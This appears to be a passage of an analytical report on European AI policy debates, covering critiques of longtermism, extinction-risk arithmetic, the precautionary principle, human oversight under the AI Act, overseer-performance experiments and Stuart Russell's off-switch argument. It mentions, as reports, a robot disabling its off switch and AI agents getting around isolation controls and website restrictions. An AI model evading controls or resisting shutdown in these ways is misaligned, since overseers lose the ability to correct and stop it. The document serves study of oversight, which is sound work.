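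### AlgorithmWatch's case

AlgorithmWatch had published a fuller argument a year earlier. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but reject artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the sole focus of debate. They criticise effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and calculation, and the related school of longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in today's decisions.

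Their first objection is to *technological determinism*, the belief that technology advances by its own logic and that society can only adapt. They see it in Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said that his company knew how to build AGI, and in the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that current trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. Among people who hold this belief, optimists expect a superintelligence to solve other problems, perhaps by inventing cheap fusion power, while pessimists try to stop it from killing everyone. Loi and colleagues argue that both groups discuss how to align a machine whose arrival they take for granted, instead of asking what AI they want and who should build it.

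The charge of determinism fits Altman better than the pessimists. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2023 article by Yudkowsky as an example of gloomy determinism, but the article demands an end to advanced AI development, and someone who wants governments to stop a technology presumably thinks they can. People can also prepare for AGI without believing that it must come, just as a city can build flood defences without believing that a flood is inevitable.

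The second objection is false precision. Loi and his co-authors write that expected-value calculations work best with frequencies people can observe, such as the results of coin tosses. Surveys of AI scientists collect personal judgements instead. The warning about surveys is fair, but the theory also allows for subjective probabilities, and the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how a consistent decision-maker could use them. Loi and his co-authors also suspect that longtermists favour dangers with short causal chains because these are easier to model. For comparison, they describe a longer chain in which human-rights violations erode democracy, the weakened democracy cannot coordinate, and society therefore fails to deal with existential threats. They call this path to collapse about as plausible as AI misalignment. That comparison is itself a subjective probability judgement, and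 they concede that the suspected bias would need empirical research.

Under the heading *illusion of neutrality*, they argue that the mathematics favours a particular moral theory. A calculation that adds up lives gives less weight to dignity and justice simply because they are hard to quantify. A policy of preventing extinction still looks impartial, because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. They prefer to treat rights as what the philosopher Robert Nozick called side-constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal is. They accept the moral idea that future people matter and reject only the arithmetic attached to it.

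They also think the arithmetic suits the companies. If AI remains controllable, profits continue, and if it does not, profits no longer matter, so a company loses nothing in the near term by worrying about extinction. Developers' reactions to actual legislation do not fit this neatly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes how business groups fought a Californian bill that would have required precautions against catastrophic harm from AI. One of them, the Chamber of Progress, said the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction", and the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

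AlgorithmWatch's alternative starts from rights, public participation and evidence. It develops fundamental-rights impact assessments, in which an organisation systematically examines whom a system could harm before using it and records the limits of the method. Its chatbot tests found that safeguards against election misinformation failed to recognise regional candidates in Germany and Switzerland. Its journalists investigate data centres, the working conditions of people who train AI, and discrimination by algorithms. AlgorithmWatch is also open to forecasting methods, as long as they do not obscure questions of justice and autonomy. It wants "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but gives no procedure for deciding how much effort an undocumented danger deserves compared with a documented one.

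### Counting only the living

According to Loi and colleagues, longtermists put extinction above everything else because they multiply "even a 1% chance" of it by a practically infinite number of future people. A simple test is to leave future people out of the calculation and see whether extinction still comes first.

About 8 billion people are alive today. A 1% chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. "Expected" means an average over many imagined repetitions, since in reality either everyone would die or nobody would. Spread over a century, this is 800,000 deaths a year, more than malaria causes now, so even someone who cares only about people alive today would have to rank the danger very high. At a probability of 0.001%, however, the expected toll falls to 80,000, or 800 a year, and many ordinary dangers are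 worse. Extinction could then rank highest only if future generations were also counted.

Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present*, a German essay on longtermism, criticises a well-known calculation by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. They assumed that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. With 10<sup>24</sup> possible future lives at stake, they concluded that every $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. The table below uses the same assumption about spending but counts only people alive now.

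| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Cost per expected life saved, if $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | $125 |
| 1% | 80 million | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | $12,500 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | $1.25 million |

Antimalarial bednets save a life for roughly $5,000. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.1%, bednets are the better purchase unless future people count, so AlgorithmWatch is right that the case for preventing extinction depends on them. But at the 1% in AlgorithmWatch's example, preventing extinction costs less per life than bednets even if only people alive today count. Future generations are then needed only for the more extreme longtermist claim that no benefit to people alive today could ever compete.

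The last column depends on a guess at least as uncertain as the probability, because nobody has measured how much $1 billion of research, or a licensing law, would lower the risk. If the money removed a hundred-thousandth of the risk instead of a hundredth, saving a life at the 1% level would cost $1.25 million. Some policies might increase the risk, for instance if a strict law in one country moved development to a less careful one. Anyone who cites the size of a catastrophe to justify a measure has to show separately that the measure would work.

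The arithmetic also doesn't show which measures are permissible. Suppose a government wanted to read everyone's private messages to catch people building dangerous AI, and that this would lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That would save 800,000 expected lives. The expected lives saved would not be enough to justify the measure under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires any limit on a right to be proportionate and to leave the essence of the right intact. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to respect for private life. Umbau quotes a similar concern from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves. They warn that preventing catastrophes could become a justification for violence or drastic limits on freedom, and they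 want democratic checks on the people who work to prevent them.

Governments that take a rights-based view still cannot ignore extinction. All 8 billion people have a right to life, and European human-rights law requires states to protect it as well as to refrain from killing. Rights limit how a government may respond to the danger, but the government still has to decide how seriously to take it.

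### Precaution without a number

Economists have distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty since Frank Knight's work in 1921, and governments often have to act under uncertainty. A ministry that spends nothing on a danger treats it as negligible, even if it declines to name a probability. One reasonable response is to look for measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates. For example, testing whether operators can shut a system down is cheap enough to be worthwhile at either a 0.1% or a 10% chance of disaster.

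Europe also has a legal principle for such situations, the precautionary principle. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s and entered the EU's treaties with the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. Its best-known wording is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference that same year: where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

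Druzin and colleagues, three lawyers in Hong Kong, apply the principle to extinction by AI, relying heavily on European cases:

- **Scope.** In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about medicines, an EU court held that the principle covers health and consumer safety as well as the environment.
- **Permission to act.** In *Gowan* (2010), a case about a pesticide, the Court of Justice allowed restrictions where studies cannot settle whether a risk exists, provided that real harm remains likely if the risk materialises and that the measures are objective and non-discriminatory.
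- **Timing.** In *Pillbox 38* (2016), the same court held that EU lawmakers had to act on e-cigarettes once they knew of serious scientific information about possible risks.
- **Human rights.** In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg cited the principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess industrial risks properly or inform the people living nearby.

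From these and other sources, the three lawyers conclude that states have a duty to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. The sources support the claim that states may regulate AI on this ground much better than the claim that they must. The International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to require the party running a risky project to prove that the project is safe, and a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that lawyers still disagreed over whether precaution was a general principle of international law.

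In a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed, an EU court upheld a ban but added that a government may not base precautions on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning one that rests on conjecture scientists have not verified. Dignum could argue that extinction by AI is such a risk, but a regulator does not have to prove that extinction is likely in order to control the steps that might lead to it, and it is no longer conjecture that agents can break through controls meant to isolate them. The AI Act similarly defines systemic risk to include reasonably foreseeable effects as well as actual ones.

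Critics of the precautionary principle point out that caution can also harm people. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that precaution can forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each carries some danger. Others object that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about existential risk. Defenders can reply that a society can still introduce a useful system after a delay, but nobody can undo an extinction. This is a strong reason for care with the most dangerous systems, but delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients whom an earlier AI-discovered cure would have saved.

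### Small harms and large catastrophes

Some researchers doubt that one must choose between present harms and existential risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that existing AI can be a "risk factor", meaning that it can make a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. A war between great powers, for instance, might not end humanity but could push the countries involved to develop more dangerous weapons. An arms race in AI could lead governments to neglect safety, and surveillance technology could give them lasting power over their citizens.

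Kasirzadeh used this idea to distinguish two kinds of existential risk. *Decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. *Accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, mass surveillance and lost jobs, which weaken institutions until some shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. A financial crisis that a healthy democracy would survive, for example, might destroy one whose citizens no longer trust the courts, the press or each other.

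AlgorithmWatch's chain from rights violations to civilisational collapse is what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative risk, though AlgorithmWatch does not use the term. If she is right, a campaigner who stops a discriminatory welfare system protects the affected families and also, slightly, society's ability to withstand later shocks. Her distinction does not make the danger easier to measure, because she assumes a critical threshold beyond which recovery is impossible but does not say where it lies. An accumulative collapse therefore has no reference class, and neither does an AI takeover.

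A group led by Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, developed a related scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had to take some account of what ordinary people want. If AI does the work, institutions lose that reason to consider people's wishes. AI-generated material could similarly come to dominate culture, and a bureaucracy run by AI could be efficient without citizens' participation. This could happen if companies and governments just kept replacing people wherever machines were cheaper, without any sudden advance in AI or a hostile system.

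This scenario is hard to regulate one system at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a version in which people lose their jobs and can then no longer afford to live, although nobody intended this outcome and no single AI system caused it. Most protection would have to come after a system's release, from control over how society adopts AI and support for people's basic needs, so trade unions and social ministries would matter at least as much as AI laboratories.

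The philosopher Petr Jedlička, who also works in Prague, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that, like the longtermists AlgorithmWatch criticises, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group are too deterministic. In their scenarios, he argues, harms reinforce one another while people hardly react, but history suggests that people would react. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to restrict the use of AI. He also expects outcomes to vary by place, because Europe's labour and welfare laws could absorb shocks that would cause open conflict elsewhere.

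Not all of Jedlička's examples support his argument. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit's group did consider revolt, and assumed that AI-equipped security forces would suppress it. Resistance would then be weaker than in the nineteenth century, when the authorities still needed human soldiers. Jedlička does not rule out a loss of control, and shows only that the decline would probably not be smooth or uniform.

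He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which fear or hope about advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development. A warning can then make its own prediction false by provoking laws or protests that prevent the disaster. This also makes it harder to state the probability of extinction, because a figure that frightens enough people may change that probability.

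## What do they mean by keeping humans in control?

The expert group and the EU's lawmakers use the term human oversight for keeping humans in control, and they mean that a competent person can follow what an AI system does, override it and stop it. Stuart Russell uses the word control differently, asking whether a machine more capable than its supervisor would accept correction at all. He thinks this depends on the kind of objective its designers gave it.

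### Oversight in the guidelines and the AI Act

The 2019 guidelines describe three arrangements under the heading *Human Agency and Oversight*. With a *human in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the expert group considered "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. With a *human on the loop*, people can intervene while they design the system and monitor it as it runs. A *human in command* oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether and when to use it. The group added that the less oversight people have over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

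The AI Act made oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, which it mostly defines by their use, for example in hiring, credit scoring, welfare or policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

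- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, which are the most likely users.

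Article 14 names automation bias as the danger. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, developers must enable overseers to be aware of it, and the Act unevenly divides responsibility for reducing it between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness is a modest goal, since a caseworker who knows about automation bias may still have only four minutes to review each file.

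Oversight should also ensure that someone answers for each decision, which is why the Vienna Manifesto wants accountable people to make any decision that can affect human rights. But a human overseer can also become a convenient person to blame. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the authority that supervises data protection in EU institutions, calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision, and the organisation that chose the system escapes it.

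The third concern is personal autonomy. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. A decision can fall under this rule even if a person signs off on it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### How well overseers do

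All of this assumes that a person who can intervene will do so when it matters. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission, tested that assumption in an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The Commission reported that the professionals followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, though their own prejudices still affected the result.

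Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, which the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. Organisations can also make it harder for people to overrule an algorithm. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used one to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers were formally free to overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

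An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its assessment in 95% of cases. The officers may have trusted the system blindly, or it may usually have been right. Only an experiment in which the researchers know the correct answers can distinguish between these explanations.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on people supervising an AI agent. Each of 36 participants had a coding agent write a Python function in six tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they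 rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed.

A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants who had just seen one found the next hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks, but in only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit the long-established finding that people supervising machines become less attentive when errors are rare, so they watch a more reliable system less closely.

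Better displays have not solved the problem so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with twelve people. Participants in the first study all worked for a large technology company and knew such agents, but they and the agent got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure looked reasonable. The paper also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of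 the two alone.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. Researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their own jobs. Real supervisors may know their material better than volunteers do, but they also have to stay attentive through an eight-hour day.

People can get better at catching errors, at least somewhat. After participants in the coding experiment saw their results halfway through, they fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, although some of that gain may come from practice. Airport security uses a related method called threat image projection, in which software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in agents'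 work in the same way, and rotating supervisors between tasks before they tire. Article 14 does not require such tests of overseers.

### Russell's problem of control

Russell's argument starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. He considers this unworkable outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, because people can seldom state completely and correctly what they want. One of his examples is a capable robot that disables its off switch because it could not fetch the coffee if somebody switched it off. The robot is dangerous because it is certain that its objective covers everything that matters, so it treats any attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

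Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. In 2017 he and three Berkeley colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, used a simple mathematical model to show why such a machine would let people switch it off.

Suppose an agent could free up storage by deleting a company's old files. It estimates an 80% chance that the owner would be glad, worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that the files are still needed, worth -30 points.

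- **Deleting without asking** is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average.
- **Doing nothing** is worth 0.
- **Asking first** is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points, because the owner will stop the deletion if the files are needed.

So the agent does best by asking and accepting the answer. In general, if *U* is the value of an action to the owner, asking is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the average of *U* or less than zero. An agent that is certain the deletion is worth 10 points gains nothing by asking. If the owner might refuse by mistake, the agent expects to do worse by asking, so it has a reason to avoid the off switch.

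The model also shows why the quality of human oversight matters to Russell's approach. Asking is worth 8 points if the owner always answers correctly. If the owner approves everything without looking, asking is worth 2 points, the same as not asking, and any delay makes it worse than not asking. If the owner spots 40% of the bad deletions, roughly the rate in the coding experiment, asking is worth 4.4 points.

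Russell's proposal faces serious objections. The possibilities the agent considers have to include the truth, and in 2018 Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, showed that errors in its designers' assumptions can remove its reason to obey. The agent also becomes less uncertain as it learns. That is fine if it learns correctly, but if it becomes confident in something false, it again has a reason to disable the switch. Developers train today's language models to predict text and then to produce answers that raters or automatic checks approve, which doesn't guarantee the uncertainty Russell wants. His account of what to aim for is sound, but nobody has yet shown how to build a large model that way.

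### How Vienna received him

Russell spoke in the digital humanists' lecture series on 8 September 2020, with Helga Nowotny, who had helped write the Vienna Manifesto, as moderator. According to the abstract in TU Wien's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he expected AI to eventually exceed people in a range of real-world decisions. He said that the danger was real, although some in mainstream AI dismissed it, and that its technical side could be solved. The university's announcement, edited by Vitt (2020), printed the abstract below the series' own list of threats, which included privacy violations, ethical concerns about AI, job losses and monopolies on the Web, but not losing control of a machine.

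He repeated the argument in a chapter of *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, a 2022 book edited by Hannes Werthner, Erich Prem, Edward Lee and Carlo Ghezzi. He quotes the manifesto's principle that people must shape technology according to human values and needs, and says he wants to go further. People cannot fully state their values, he argues, so engineers should build machines that respond to those values whatever they turn out to be. His example, a social media algorithm, is close to the editors' own concerns. If its objective is clicks, it will learn to make users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to satisfy.

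The most direct answer came from Lee, Russell's colleague at Berkeley, in the same part of the book. His essay *Are We Losing Control?* lists runaway superintelligence among the fears of the age but rejects the title's question, because "we can't lose what we don't have". He argues that engineers, like mutations in evolution, produce variants, while users, markets and existing tools determine which of them spread, so the best anyone can do is nudge the process. He also doubts human oversight, since a human in the loop "does not necessarily help" if the machine is already influencing what that human thinks. His slides for the movement's 2022 summer school, *Are We In Control?*, list keeping humans in the loop under "meagre mitigations".

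Lee's argument is a problem for Russell, because agents that ask fewer questions might well do better in a market. But a society can have firm control over a particular machine without controlling where technology is going. Lifts, for example, have emergency brakes, although nobody planned how lifts would develop.

Russell was invited back to Vienna, where he discussed his work in public at a café on Karlsplatz on 28 July 2022, during a large AI conference. TU Wien CAIML's *AI and Algorithms* (2022) announced that he would explain why a superintelligent AI could destroy everyone. The digital humanists hosted and published him, but Prem's later survey of the field shows that they did not take up the problem he raised.

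### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, such as sending emails, changing records and paying invoices, and ten of them are harmful. Its supervisor has time to check 200 of the 10,000 properly, and recognises a harmful action four times out of ten when looking at it, as in the coding experiment.

Keeping a human in the loop for every decision is impractical. One person approving 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day would have 2.9 seconds for each, and checking them all properly would take 50 supervisors. The company could instead hold only the riskiest kinds of action, such as payments and deletions, until the supervisor approves them. If these come to 200 a day and include half of the day's ten harmful actions, the supervisor will see five and stop two before they do any damage.

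A human on the loop might check a random 2% of actions after the fact. This works well for common faults. If the agent mishandled one invoice in twenty, about ten of the 200 daily checks would involve an error. But with only ten harmful actions a day, the sample would include one every five days on average, and the supervisor would recognise one about every twelve or thirteen days. The EDPS also warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and does nothing for people whose cases aren't checked.

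Software that raises alerts would help. If it flagged 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, it would raise about 209 alerts a day, of which nine would be real. The supervisor could check nearly all the alerts and would recognise three or four of the harmful actions. But 19 out of 20 alerts would be false, and attention fades in this kind of work. The software also has to detect what the agent is doing, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models are becoming harder to oversee.

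The human in command decides in advance what the agent may do. If a company bars its agent from making payments, then as long as the bar holds, the agent can't make a harmful payment and nobody has to check for one. Such limits can fail, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them.

The kind of agent Russell wants would choose which actions to raise with its supervisor. Suppose it is unsure about 150 actions, including eight of the ten harmful ones.

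| Arrangement | Harmful actions the supervisor sees, out of ten | Harmful actions the supervisor recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 200 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Approval for the 200 riskiest actions | 5 | 2 |
| Software alerts | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Agent asks when unsure | 8 | 3.2 |

The inputs are invented, except for the supervisor's recognition rate, which may not carry over from code to invoices. Still, by this count Russell's approach does no better than ordinary alerts. Its advantage comes after the supervisor refuses an action. An agent with a fixed objective may look for another route, as Claude did when it worked around restrictions on real websites in 2026. An agent that is uncertain what people want would treat the refusal as evidence and should drop similar actions too, so three refusals today could prevent many more tomorrow. It would also leave the stop button alone, which matters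 because an agent working around the clock takes over 400 actions in the hour a supervisor might need to notice that something is wrong.

The agent was sure about the remaining two harmful actions. The supervisor has 50 checks left, enough for one in 200 of the actions the agent did not ask about, and will almost certainly miss both. Adding a second supervisor would help more than choosing more cleverly what to check. If two people independently reviewed each flagged action and each recognised 40% of the bad ones, together they would recognise 64%, though in practice people tend to overlook the same things.

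### What each meaning leaves out

Both ideas of control involve a person stopping the machine. Article 14 assumes that the machine will halt when somebody presses the stop button. That is reasonable for a program that scores loan applications, but much less so for an agent that can find ways around its restrictions. Russell tries to explain what would make such an agent halt, but his explanation depends on a person whose refusals are meaningful, and the evidence suggests that overseers often fail to refuse when they should.

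Article 14 also covers only high-risk uses, so an agent that writes software for its own developer can fall outside it. The later Code of Practice for general-purpose models directly addresses loss of control.

Russell's approach doesn't protect people from the officials an AI system defers to, a gap the digital humanists would notice first. A welfare ministry could have a perfectly deferential AI system that asks officials whenever it is unsure and stops when they tell it to. If the officials want to cut off families without a hearing, the system will learn that this is what they want. The families need a reason for the decision, an official who has to answer for it and a court that can reverse it.

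## Whose values should AI serve, and who decides?

The Commission's expert group and the ethicists around Luciano Floridi think AI should serve values based on fundamental rights. Many alignment researchers instead train a system on people's judgements, or on principles its developer has written. Vienna's digital humanists want designers to work out the values with the people a system affects, under rules set by democratic institutions.

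These approaches can diverge widely. For example, a city might have €400,000 for tenants facing eviction and want software to recommend who gets it. Four hundred households need €1,000 each, which would lower each one's risk of eviction by 20 percentage points. Another ten households include a wheelchair user and need €8,000 each, because accessible flats are expensive. That would lower each one's risk by 40 points. Software that aims only to prevent as many evictions as possible would give everything to the 400 and prevent 80 evictions on average. If the city helped the ten first, it could afford to help only 320 of the others and would prevent 68.

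### Values from fundamental rights

Europe's best-known AI principles came from medical ethics and were only later tied to rights. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared 47 principles from six existing sets. The sets came from bodies as different as the UK House of Lords and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that warns of extinction by AI. Four rules for doctors covered nearly all of the principles: do good, avoid harm, respect patients' choices and treat people fairly. *AI4People* added a fifth, explicability, so that the many people AI affects can question the few who design it.

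Floridi and colleagues propose a "decide-to-delegate" model of autonomy, in which people should keep the power to choose which decisions to hand to machines. People may hand over a decision for a strong reason, such as better results, but they should be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Floridi and colleagues also asked governments to find out through public participation which tasks should never go to AI.

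In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018, the expert group AI HLEG adopted all five principles and based them on fundamental rights, which it called their "bedrock". For example, it reasoned that because every human being has dignity, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, and that informed consent is a way to protect that freedom in practice. The final guidelines kept this foundation but dropped beneficence, the duty to do good, which is the hardest of the five to trace back to a right. The EU AI Act later repeated the group's seven requirements in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding by itself.

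Human rights have a practical advantage over ethical principles because European governments have already accepted these rights and courts enforce them. People have never fully agreed on ethical standards, and Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* praises the guidelines for addressing this problem by building on human rights. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) adds that obeying the law is only the minimum. It compares obeying the law to playing by the rules of a game, and ethics to playing well.

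Rights would change the city's software considerably. The expert group's draft guidelines say that governments should never systematically score citizens, and that people should be able to opt out of automated treatment and appeal decisions. The EU's Charter and many national laws also forbid disability discrimination, so the city would struggle to defend a ranking that leaves out all ten wheelchair users because their flats cost more. But the ban does not settle whether the city must help all ten or only five, and the draft guidelines say there is no set way to resolve conflicts between their principles.

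Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced the same limit in 2010. It held that the state must guarantee everyone the minimum needed for a dignified existence, but that the constitution does not specify the amount and parliament must work it out using a transparent method and reliable figures.

### Values learned from people

Alignment researchers often avoid writing down values. In a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind popularised from 2017, people compare two outputs of a system and pick the better one. A program then learns to score outputs so that the scores predict these choices. If outputs A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the chance that someone prefers A is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>). When 70% of people prefer A, its score ends up about 0.85 above B's. Finally, developers train the system to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty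 for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Russell's proposed machines would also learn what people prefer, but would remain uncertain about it.

The city could ask residents to compare pairs of applicants and train its software on their choices, but it might not like the result. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot found in 2006 that people across Europe considered the elderly most deserving of help, followed by sick and disabled people, then the unemployed, with immigrants last. Software that learned these preferences accurately would probably treat wheelchair users better than the eviction-minimising program does, but rank immigrants last.

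Comparisons also record what people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60 of 100 residents mildly prefer spending the money on playgrounds, while the other 40 are about to lose their homes and desperately want rent grants. Playgrounds would score 0.41 points higher, the same as if the 40 cared no more than the 60.

Developers have also added written principles to the training of their models. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written text, replacing many of the human comparisons. An early version of the text borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so human rights can also shape a model through this method. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer version, which mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement, with only a few absolute prohibitions.

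A sentence in Anthropic's constitution forbidding discrimination by origin would protect immigrants better than residents' votes would. But the company writes the constitution, and a tenant who thinks the model misapplied it cannot enforce it in court. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with the company's own text, and a model trained on the public version showed less social bias in tests. The experiment suggests that ordinary people can write usable principles, though Anthropic decided whom to ask and was free to ignore the answers.

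### The objection to ethics as optimisation

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think it is a mistake to program ethics as a calculation, in which a designer gives every possible outcome a value and the machine chooses the action with the highest expected value. They object regardless of whether the values stand for happiness, profit or the preservation of nature, because any such calculation allows large gains for some people to outweigh the rights of others. Doctors must try to save an injured motorcyclist even if his organs could save several patients, and a judge may not convict an innocent person to deter other crimes.

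They call this principle non-comparability, and justify it with the American philosopher John Rawls's objection that utilitarians ignore the "separateness of persons". A student can give up free evenings for a better career, because the same person makes the sacrifice and gets the reward. But when a government sacrifices one person for another, nobody experiences both the loss and the gain. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground.

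The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that unanimous wishes can conflict with individual freedom. In his example, a prude would rather read a scandalous book himself than let his neighbour enjoy it, and the neighbour would rather watch him suffer through it than read it herself. Both therefore prefer that the prude, rather than the neighbour, reads the book. But if each decided for themselves, the neighbour would read it and the prude would not. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude that freedom should usually take priority over optimisation.

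Their main illustration is the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer called VIKI has robots lock people in their homes to protect humanity from itself. They see VIKI as a utilitarian without moral judgement. A safety researcher would see a textbook alignment failure, since VIKI interpreted its rules for protecting people in a way its makers never intended. Both readings are fair, and the Munich philosophers and AI safety researchers agree that a powerful machine should not pursue a single goal without limits.

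The objection works well against the program that ignores all ten wheelchair users, but it doesn't apply to all software. Engineers often write programs that discard every option that breaks a rule, then rank the rest by how well they meet a goal. The city could set aside money for accessible flats and use the remainder to prevent as many evictions as possible. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept optimisation within such limits.

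Constraints are harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose each automated decision has a 0.1% chance of wrongly cutting off a family entitled to help. A program forbidden from ever risking a rights violation could not decide anything, but allowing a 0.1% risk already means weighing rights against convenience. Human institutions have this problem too, since any criminal court will sometimes convict an innocent person.

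Scarcity is another difficulty. Non-comparability forbids taking something from one person to benefit another, but the city isn't taking anything from its tenants; it just can't help all of them. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld discuss such cases as moral dilemmas, in which a person has two obligations, can meet only one and feels guilty either way. They argue that computers cannot model dilemmas, because a computer always delivers an unambiguous result. That seems wrong about output, since a program can report that it has no recommendation and pass the case to an official. The stronger part of their argument is that a computer cannot feel guilty or answer for the choice.

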